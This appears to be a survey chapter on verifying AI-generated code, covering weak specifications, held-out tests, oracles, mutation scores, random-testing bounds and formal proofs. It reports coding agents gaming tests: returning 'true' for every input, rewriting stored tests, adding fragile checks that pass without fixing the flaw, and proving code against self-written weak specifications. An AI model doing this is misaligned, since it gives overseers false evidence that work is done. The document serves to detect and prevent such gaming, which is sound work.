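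A changed program that still satisfies the specification doesn't by itself show that the specification is weak, because some changes don't affect the output. For example, a loop that keeps the largest number so far gives the same answer whether it replaces that number when the next one is greater or when the next one is greater or equal. To show that the specification is weak, the checker also needs an input on which the original and changed programs give different outputs.

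*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for pairs of programs that satisfy the same specification but return different results on some input. In one example, a function should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition required only that the answer be at least 0. The tool replaced the whole program with "return 0", which passed verification, and found an input on which the two programs differ. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Anyone can confirm this without trusting the tool by running the verifier on both programs and then running both on that input.

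The opposite claim, that a specification allows only one output, needs a proof. The verifier must prove that two outputs for the same input are equal, using only the fact that both meet the postcondition. This is the argument above for r and s.

For 3,910 Dafny functions from two benchmarks, Silva and colleagues were able to determine whether the specification allowed more than one output, and in 3,323 cases it did. One of the benchmarks, *VeriEquivBench* (2025), already labelled its specifications "strong" or "weak", but among its files with a single function, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Human annotators had labelled the other benchmark and made far fewer errors, 20 in 218, but 19 of those were also weak specifications labelled strong.

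Weak specifications occur in serious systems too. Silva and colleagues recount how Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that stops IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system, from carrying out a repeated request twice. The damaged version still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

Allowing exactly one output is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good specification. A specification of the *smallest* element allows exactly one output but is useless to someone who wants the largest. If a search function may return any position at which a number occurs, its specification should allow all of those positions.

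### Proving simple expected consequences

A good specification should imply the facts its author takes for granted. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) use ordinary test cases to check this. The verifier must prove each expected result using only the function's precondition and postcondition, not its body. For example, a search of the sorted list 1, 4, 4, 6 must return −1 for 3 and position 1 or 2 for 4, counting from 0.

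For the largest element, the corresponding test is to prove that the result for 5, 3, 7 is 7. From "at least as large as every element" the verifier can conclude only that the result is 7 or more, so the proof fails and reveals the gap in the specification. This method is stronger than trying a list of wrong outputs, at least for the inputs tested, because a proof that the result is 7 excludes every other number, including wrong answers such as 8 that nobody thought to list. More general consequences are also worth trying to prove. Neither reordering the list nor adding a number smaller than one already there should change the result.

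A proof can fail even when the program is correct, because verifiers often need hints for facts that look obvious to a person. In the study, 56% of the programs needed some. A successful proof can also mislead, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Silva and colleagues check for this by adding a false statement and having the verifier try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the specification is useless.

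### Comparing two formalisations, and asking the user

All these checks rely on someone knowing the right answers. Where that knowledge is scarce, a checker can have the requirement formalised twice, independently, and look for an input-output pair that one version accepts and the other rejects. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does this by running both versions on automatically generated values. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) expresses each task in two different formal representations. Any disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong or that the requirement is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may be based on the same misreading of the requirement.

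*claimcheck* (2026) checks a formal specification against its original requirement by comparing the two in English. One call to a language model receives the specification without the requirement and describes in plain words what it guarantees. Another call compares that description with the requirement. The first call must leave out the requirement because a model that is given it may describe what the author wanted instead of what the specification guarantees. In one of the tool's examples, the specification keeps every word of its requirement, yet a program can satisfy it by returning zero.

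Such comparisons depend on the judgement of the models that make them. *VeriEquivBench* used a similar comparison between English descriptions during its construction, but many of its supposedly strong specifications were still weak.

Only the person who wants the program can settle what it should do. Lahiri uses the request "remove duplicates" as an example. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another would expect 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number dropped entirely. Most people would find it hard to judge a formula for either reading, but they can say at once which list they want.

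TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others built, uses test cases to check what the user wants a program to do. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and shows the user a proposed result to approve or reject. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might propose 2, 2 as the result for the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. If the user rejects it, TiCoder removes every candidate that keeps repeats. The user's answers are kept as tests. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems.

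Open-ended questions seem to help less. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), a model asked up to ten clarifying questions before a separate model call wrote the specification in Lean's formal language. In the best set-up, the share of correct specifications among 189 tasks rose by 6.3 points to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and wrote the specification, the share fell. The losses were largest in the postconditions, so a model could still omit or garble what the answers revealed when it wrote the formula. A language model with access to the reference solution played the developer who answered the questions, and real users would presumably know less.

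### When one model writes both the specification and the code

A generator that misunderstands a task can write the misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that its code conforms. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Four models each read a requirement in English, wrote a specification, and then wrote a program for the verifier to check against that specification.

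The researchers had their own list of obligations for each task, which the models never saw, and used a solver to test whether the generated specification covered them. For a postcondition, the generated version has to imply the obligation. For a precondition, the obligation has to imply the generated version, so every input the task allows must also meet the generated precondition. Otherwise a model could gain by excluding the difficult inputs.

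The verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% were both accepted and backed by a specification that covered every obligation. So more than a third of the accepted programs were proved against a specification that left out part of the task. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 84.5% of its programs accepted and about 60% meeting both conditions.

Feedback from the verifier improves the code but leaves the specification as it was, so more programs can pass verification with an inadequate specification. When DeepSeek V3.2 could repair its C programs after a failed proof, the number that verified rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, while the number that also had an adequate specification rose only from 8 to 11, so the verification results alone overstated the improvement.

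Writing a fuller specification can also lower the share of programs that verify. Qian and colleagues tried having the models list every requirement before formalising it. Average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified before any repair fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, probably because there was more to prove. If the generator is optimising for a passing verdict, a weaker specification is the easiest way to get one, and training that rewards verification would push towards weaker specifications even if nobody intended it.

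The obvious remedy is for someone else to supply the specification and finalize it before the generator writes any code. This doesn't have to make verification harder. The verifier accepted 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's first attempts when the researchers wrote the specifications, compared with 84.5% when the model wrote its own. If the generator has to draft the specification, the draft should go through the checks above before the generator receives any results from the verifier.

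### Faults in benchmarks that people had checked

Specifications that people have curated can also be wrong. In formal mathematics, the theorem statement serves as the specification, and a proof can be correct even when the statement differs from the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. It ran automatic checkers over about 10,300 problems, counting 13 released versions separately, and got 4,833 findings.

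Most of those findings are warnings. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A statement that contains either operation may mean something its author did not intend, or it may be harmless. The checkers proved a fault in 398 cases. Even that count is not an error rate, because the same fault can recur in several versions of a collection, and 199 of the findings were unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

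One problem in an earlier version of CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a word. Its formal statement assumed that no smaller number was a period, but under the definition in use Lean could trivially prove that one was. Because the assumptions were contradictory, any conclusion could be proved from them. In another case, the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list by proving a formal version weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

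Faults in problem statements can lower or raise proving models' scores. Two proving models had solved none of 20 problems whose statements had proven faults. After researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

Language models were useful for finding candidates for review but poor at giving verdicts. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults it was asked about, but only 24% of its alarms were right, so a person would still have to check every alarm.

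### Whether a specification is as hard to get right as the program

If experts make mistakes like these, it is fair to ask what we gain from a specification. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) argues against the belief that specifications are simpler than the code they describe. On this view, writing down everything a program must do is already programming, so a specification only moves the difficulty out of the code and into the specification itself.

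Good evidence supports the objection. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines and the median specification has 26. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved that all the reference programs met their specifications, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. For problems of this size, the proof is no longer the obstacle once the program and specification are correct.

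A reply to the blog post, *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, argues that a specification describes a set of programs and is sufficient once its author would accept any of them. Both a simple loop and a version that divides the list among a hundred processors meet the two conditions for the largest element. The gap between specification and program grows as the program becomes faster and more intricate, so the blog post's objection is strongest for short, plain code, which makes up many small artifacts.

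Even a specification as long as the program is useful if a different author wrote it, because a mistake in one will usually conflict with the other. The proof will then fail, and someone will investigate. But if the specification omits a requirement, the proof can succeed even when the program violates that requirement, so the checks in this section concentrate on wrong behavior that a specification allows.

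A partial specification is often enough. For code that approves payments, one line can state that the total must never exceed the account balance, and a violation would be expensive. Lahiri describes a range from single tests, through conditions that the program checks as it runs, to full specifications for proof. He reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, without specifying those projects completely. A partial specification lets some wrong programs through by design, so anyone reporting the result has to name the property that was checked and should not call the program "correct".

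Another option is a reference implementation, a program so simple that a reader can see it is right, even if it is too slow to use. To find the largest element of a list, it could sort the list and return the last number. Serbanuta and colleagues give a less trivial example, a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit. The actual code must stay within 32 bits at each step of the calculation. The reference version works with numbers of unlimited size and tests whether the result fits, and the proof shows that the two agree on every input.

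A reference implementation gives one answer for each input, so it rules out "return 0", which a weak postcondition accepts. The reference can still be wrong, and if the generator wrote it, it may be wrong in the same way as the code. It can also lead the checker to reject correct code, as the old sorting program did when customers had the same age. To avoid this, the checker has to compare only what the requirement fixes, which in that case is the order of the ages and the set of customers.

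## Testing with cases the generator has not seen

The easiest way to check an artifact against its specification is to run it and look at the results. A *held-out test* is one that the generator has not seen and cannot read or change. Because the generator can't tailor its code to such a test, passing it is evidence that the code works on other inputs too.

### Writing and guarding the tests

The tester should write test cases from the requirement, without reading the generated code. Suppose a shop charges $4 for delivery, but nothing on orders of $50 or more. A tester working from that rule would try totals of $49.99, $50 and $50.01 and expect fees of $4, $0 and $0. Suppose the generated code waives the fee only when the total is *more* than $50. A tester who runs the code and records its outputs will write down $4 as the right fee for a $50 order, so the test will pass while the fault is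 there and fail once someone fixes it.

Tests copied from correct code cause a different problem, because they can check for details that are not in the requirement. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 98 graded stages of software projects in a benchmark for coding agents. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that an agent could not have inferred. Project parts with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

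The tests belong on a machine or account that the generator can't reach while it works. Hiding the test files may not be enough. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent real projects to repair, and also removed the version history, which would have revealed the fix.

The artifact should run in its own process, without network access and with limits on time and memory. A separate program, the test harness, sends it an input and compares the output with an expected result that the artifact never sees. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier audit that found this separation missing in an experiment on automatic repair. The program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the harness let the altered interpreter help judge its own tests.

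Feedback is harder to limit, because a generator needs information about its errors to fix them. One solution is to keep two sets of tests. The generator has unlimited access to the development tests and their results, but the final tests run only after it has finished.

An experiment described by Wu, Feng and colleagues shows the risk of relying on the development tests alone. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, repaired software issues, and AI-written development tests checked the repairs. Among the repairs that passed, 50 of Claude's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed hidden tests. After the models revised their work using the development test results, the counts were 64 of 251 and 71 of 198. For Claude, the number of repairs that passed the development tests rose by 22, and the number that passed them but failed the hidden tests rose by 14.

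A final test becomes a development test as soon as information about it reaches the generator, and the tester then needs a new one. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports on an AI-built compiler that mistranslated six of 100 randomly generated programs. After some fixes, all six worked on a rerun of the same 100. The rerun confirms the fixes for those six programs, but measuring how often the compiler still fails would require new programs.

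### Kinds of oracle

Each test needs an oracle, and every kind of oracle lets some wrong programs through. The example in the table is a function that returns the shortest route between two towns and the length of that route.

| Oracle | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expected output | The shortest route between two particular towns is 12 km | One that stores the answers to the tests |
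| General property | The route follows real roads, and their lengths add up to the total | One that takes a detour |
| Relation between outputs | If all roads are two-way, the distance is the same in both directions | One that returns 0 km for every pair |
| Fuzzing | Random input never makes the function crash | Any wrong program that doesn't crash |
| Trusted reference program | A slow program that tries every route finds the same length | One that shares a mistake with the reference |

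Tests with fixed outputs tend to be few because someone has to work out each output. They are best for boundaries such as the $50 order. Properties and relations apply to any permitted input, so a computer can generate thousands of tests from one of them. Relations are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer. A program that ignores its input often satisfies them, but adding a few tests with fixed outputs will catch it.

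Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input and watching for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. The tester doesn't need to specify what the program should do. In one study that Wu, Feng and colleagues summarise, checks for crashes and memory errors alone rejected 321 of 427 repairs already labelled as wrong. But crashes can take up too much of the tester's attention. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), about a compiler for machine-learning programs, reports that AI agents left to fuzz it came to focus more on crashes, which are easy to notice, and less on wrong results that produced no error.

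Comparing an artifact with a reference program works only on inputs that the requirement permits. In early tests of XLA, random inputs included negative numbers for a function that takes square roots. Such inputs and harmless rounding differences produced far more alarms than there were real faults. The engineers found that even a 5% rate of false alarms would lead developers to ignore the tool.

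A difference between two programs' outputs needs an explanation before it counts as a fault. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) compared a compiler with a version that AI agents had rewritten in another language, using 22,062 test records. The outputs differed in 37 cases. Two involved programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, and the other 35 came from linking code from two compilers that pass data in different ways. The researchers also tested the comparison by planting faults in the new compiler's translation steps, and it detected every one.

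The requirement often doesn't determine which program is right. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study that compared 877 AI-written repairs with the developers' own fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of those, judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a large test against a trusted reference. Carlini reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with no internet access, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000.

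The test suites were many small programs, so each agent could work on a different failure. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder because it is one large program. When it failed to run, nobody could tell which of its files the new compiler had mistranslated, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His harness compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one of sixteen suspect files were miscompiled, halving the suspects each time would find it in four rounds. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search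 for pairs.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most suites. But the agents had used such tests to guide their work, so that figure is not a held-out result. For one family, the compiler calls GCC to compile the code for an early stage of start-up, because its own output for that stage was too large. Carlini discloses this, but an artifact that can call the reference it is tested against could pass any comparison with it. A tester can prevent that by removing the reference from the machine that runs the artifact.

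The compiler did much worse on random programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group created the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites an early trial in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. YARPGen provides the expected output for each program, but Csmith doesn't, so the tester has to compare the results of two compilers. Established compilers make mistakes too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found with Csmith, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

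Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repair the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each generator revealed no further mistranslations.

This result is relevant to the claim, mentioned earlier, that the compiler hard-codes values for its tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* predicts that the compiler will not generalise, but 11 small repairs would hardly have been enough if its whole design had been specialised to the tests. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another AI-written compiler, whose developers had relied on one small set of benchmarks. Most random inputs exposed a fault or a rejected optimisation, but after a modest number of repairs, new inputs exposed none. Both compilers had many separate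 faults and showed little sign of systematic gaming, although random programs would probably miss a special case written for one particular test.

### StrongDM's held-out scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems, has built a development process around hidden tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team of three whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. When agents were trying to pass narrow tests, they took shortcuts such as returning "true" for every input. They could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

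The team therefore writes *scenarios*, which describe how a user would work through a task from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the practice to hiring an outside team of testers.

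The team had agents build working imitations of six services that its software connects to, including Okta, Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of test scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real services. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with its popular client libraries.

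The arrangement hides the tests and isolates the software, but its oracle is weak. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a model judging code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. The team must also trust the imitation services, since software that works with an inaccurate copy of Okta may fail with the real one. Because the agents revise the software in response to the scenarios, the scenarios gradually become development tests unless the team withholds some. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults the scenarios caught or missed, so the case illustrates the method but not how well it works.

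### How test suites accept wrong code

Public benchmarks give the best measurements of what test suites miss. An early example is EvalPlus, a 2023 project that gave HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, about 80 times as many tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues explain that it combined inputs written by a language model with automatic variations on them, discarded inputs that a task did not permit, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. The larger suite exposed wrong programs that the original had accepted.

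SWE-bench, also from 2023, has the same weakness on a larger scale. It gives an agent an issue report from an open-source Python project and checks the agent's patch, or code change, with the project's own tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The projects' developers had written the tests to check a particular fix, so they had little reason to anticipate every wrong one.

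In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the 500 problems and ran them on 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one problem, a patch had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that did not convert other kinds of password to text.

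Ma and colleagues found a higher figure with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the same 500 problems according to the hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for new tests that the model's patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. After the audit, only 58.2% of the problems still counted as solved, so the audit rejected nearly a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. It may have rejected somewhat too many, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix on a point that the issue report left open.

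These are rates at which agents passed the tests without completing the task, whether by mistake or by gaming. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models repair six serious security flaws. The models often added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place.

Benchmark tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or features that the task description omitted. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. Strengthening tests can introduce the same fault. Yu and colleagues had to revise their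 new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because those tests depended on details of the developers' fix.

Some of the answers had also leaked. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. In one example, Google's model needed only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

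OpenAI retracted that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that check too little in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Even a sound leaderboard would only describe a model's average performance, so anyone who wants to use a program the model wrote still has to test it.

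### Coverage and mutation score

One common measure of how thorough a test suite is is *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. For the delivery fee, orders of $20 and $80 run both branches of the code, so coverage is 100%. But if the tests check only that the fee isn't negative, they would also accept a fee of $400. Coverage can therefore reveal untested code, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong result.

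The *mutation score* measures whether the tests notice mistakes. The tester makes small changes to a program, as in the checks on specifications described earlier, and counts how many of the altered versions fail at least one test. Take three altered versions of the correct delivery code:

- one that charges $4 on an order of exactly $50
- one that charges $5 where it should charge $4
- one that charges $1 where delivery should be free

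Tests that check only for a negative fee catch none of the three altered versions. Tests for the exact fee on orders of $20 and $80 catch two, and a test for the exact fee on a $50 order catches the third. Altered versions that behave just like the original don't count towards the score.

Yu and colleagues measured how much each approach adds. Their initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch for 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch the ones that still passed, which raised the number to 251.

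A test suite can get a high mutation score and still miss a requirement that the program ignores. If the shop must refuse negative totals, and neither the code nor the tests deal with them, the score can be 100%. A stricter measure is whether the suite can tell right programs from wrong ones across a varied collection. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study of 619 tasks in which the best set-up wrote tests that distinguished the faulty original from the developers' fix in 59.29% of tasks. Its tests accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one in only 9.21% of tasks. The benchmarks' own tests determined which patches counted as right or wrong, and those tests have the weaknesses described above.

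### What a run of passes proves

Random tests allow a numerical claim about how often an artifact fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that probability is exactly 5%:

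(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> is about e<sup>−3/n</sup>, which for large n is close to 1 − 3/n. The bound is therefore about 3/n. After 200 tests with no failures, it is about 1.5%.

This means an artifact with a failure rate above 1.5% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 200 tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the artifact's failure rate is below 1.5%, because that probability also depends on how common bad artifacts are. The tester needs about 3,000 passes without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

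Two real faults, from a study of separately produced programs that a later section describes, show how much a 200-case screen can miss:

| Failures per million inputs | Chance of passing 200 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | 92% | about 7,150 |
| 10,469 | 12% | about 285 |

For the fault in the first row, p is 0.000419, so the chance that all 200 tests miss it is 0.999581<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.92. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for n gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of catching a fault, which is roughly 3/p. The second fault affects about one input in a hundred, and 200 tests would still miss it about one time in eight.

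In Regehr's tests, the compiler passed 200,000 tests in a row with each generator, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.0015%, or about one failure in 67,000 programs. The count includes only tests run after the last fix, because the earlier ones ran on a different version of the compiler. The bound applies only to programs like those the generators produce, and Regehr expects the compiler to have more bugs in parts of C that the generators don't use.

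### Limits of random testing

The bound is valid only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a tester draws order totals uniformly at random from one cent to $1,000. The faulty delivery code, which goes wrong only at exactly $50, fails on one input in 100,000 and will almost certainly pass 200 tests. But customers may add items until they qualify for free delivery. If 5% of real orders come to exactly $50, the code will overcharge on all of them.

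Recorded inputs from real use are the best source of test cases where they exist. A tester should also try boundary values, but those tests don't count towards n because the tester didn't draw them at random. Random tests will almost certainly miss a planted fault like the 64-bit trigger described earlier.

For many systems, testing also cannot confirm a very low failure rate, because it would take too long. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software, such as flight controls, for which a typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

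A small function can run much faster. At a microsecond per call, three billion tests take 50 minutes if the oracle keeps up. But when the bound is one failure in a billion, a slight mismatch between the test inputs and the real ones matters more than the number of tests. If one real input in a million is of a kind the tests never include, the true failure rate could be a thousand times the bound.

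The bound also assumes that the tester has tried only one artifact. Suppose a generator submits up to ten versions to the same 200 hidden tests, receives only "fail" after each unsuccessful attempt, and stops when one passes. The failures do not reveal which inputs caused them, so the hidden tests do not influence what the versions contain. The tester can allow for ten chances of a lucky pass by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/10, which raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.6%.

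Detailed feedback weakens the bound far more. A report on which of the 200 tests failed can take 2<sup>200</sup> forms, and the generator could respond to each with a different program. If the tester allows for all of them, the bound after a single report is about 51%. In practice a generator may not exploit the report that fully, but the tests can no longer rule it out.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed the same effect in data analysis, where repeated adjustment against one held-out set can produce a good score on pure noise. They proposed adding random noise to the answers and limiting what each one reveals, so that the set stays useful for longer. A tester who can generate random inputs can draw new tests for every attempt, but the number of attempts still matters. If a generator submits ten programs, each as faulty as the one that fails on 10,469 inputs in a million, the chance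 that at least one passes its own fresh set of 200 tests is about 73%.

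## Proving that generated code meets its specification

A verifier derives logical conditions from the code and its specification. If it proves them all, the code meets the specification on every permitted input, including those nobody tested.

### How a verifier handles a loop

The function below returns the largest element of a list a, whose n elements are a[0], a[1] and so on.

1. Set best to a[0] and i to 1.
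2. While i is less than n, replace best with a[i] if a[i] is greater, then add 1 to i.
3. Return best.

As before, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and at least as large as every element. The loop is hard to verify because it can run any number of times, and the verifier can't check every list length separately. The verifier instead relies on an *invariant*, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. A suitable invariant here is that i is between 1 and n, and best is the largest of the first i elements. For the list 5, 3, 7, best is 5 when i is 1, 5 when i is 2, and 7 when i is 3.

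From the code, the specification and the invariant, the verifier derives four conditions.

| Condition | What needs proving | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The invariant holds before the first pass | The list has at least one element, and a[0] is the largest of the first one |
| Step | If the invariant holds and i is less than n, it holds again after one more pass | If a[i] is greater than best, it is greater than everything before it. Otherwise best is still the largest |
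| Exit | If the invariant holds and i is not less than n, the postcondition holds | i must equal n, so best is the largest of all n elements |
| Termination | The loop ends | n − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0 |

The verifier must also show that a[i] exists whenever the loop reads it, which follows from i being less than n. The step condition covers only one pass through the loop, but together with the entry condition it covers lists of any length.

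As in the search for security flaws, a solver proves a condition by showing that no values make it false. Suppose the invariant required best to be at least as large as each of the first i elements, but omitted the requirement that best be one of them. The exit condition would then fail, and the solver could return the counterexample best = 9 for the list 5, 3, 7. The program never reaches that state, but the weaker invariant allows it. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the code is wrong or only that the invariant is incomplete, and someone has to find out which.

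Most of the work is finding invariants and other intermediate facts. Xie and colleagues report that in VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust problems, the median proof has 94 lines, nearly three times as many as the median program. To verify a function that reverses the digits of an integer, Claude Opus 5.5 used the invariant that finishing the calculation from the current state gives the expected answer. Serbanuta and colleagues report that the model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes.

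### Solvers, proof assistants and bounded checks

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, send the conditions to an automatic solver. A person or a model supplies the invariants and some hints, and the solver tries to complete the proof. This is convenient when it works, but the solver may run for hours without an answer, and a small edit to the code can break a proof that used to succeed. The result is also hard to check independently. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that nobody can re-check a pass from Verus outside Verus, so the solver and the software that prepares its input belong to the trusted base.

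Lean requires an explicit proof, which a model can write with the help of automated tools. A small program called the *proof kernel* then checks every step, and anyone can repeat the check. Most software isn't written in Lean, but Serbanuta and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean automatically and ran 19,555 test cases on the translations, all of which gave the same output as the original programs. These tests are good evidence that the translator is correct, but they don't prove it, so the translator has to be trusted along with the kernel.

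A *bounded model checker* avoids the need for invariants by examining every execution in which each loop runs no more than a fixed number of times. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to C programs that GPT-5.1 wrote for 17 tasks. GPT-5.1 also inserted assertions, such as "the array is now sorted", and the checkers tried to prove them with a limit of five passes per loop. Of 514 assertions, they proved 474 outright and five more assuming earlier assertions were true. Fourteen of the remaining 35 came from one task, where approximations made during checking produced false counterexamples.

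These proofs cover a reduced version of each program, in which the model lowered the constants so that no loop runs more than five times. One task was to sort up to 100 numbers and count the swaps. If the program kept the count in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, every assertion about the count would pass in the reduced version, because sorting five numbers takes at most 10 swaps. Sorting 100 numbers can take 4,950 swaps, which would overflow the byte.

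A verdict based on some inputs can be wrong for others. In *FCP*, a system for checking AI-generated artifacts against the original request, Shashank (2026) obtained 2,263 verdicts by checking code on a limited set of inputs, then tried to extend them to all inputs. Of these, 2,245 were confirmed and seven were wrong for inputs outside the original set. The other eleven could be confirmed only up to a bound, and four of those failed beyond it. Bounded checking works best when the bound covers every input the artifact will receive, for example when a form never has more than five fields. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* recommends bounded checking for straightforward code and unbounded proof for data structures that rely heavily on pointers.

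### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described how an operating system kernel could safely run a program from an untrusted source. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presented the method for host systems in general. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may use. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running it. The host doesn't need a digital signature, an outside authority or any checks while the program runs.

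The receiver must work out the conditions the proof must establish from the program it received. Otherwise, a dishonest producer could send a valid proof about a different program. If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will no longer be valid for it, unless the altered program also obeys the policy.

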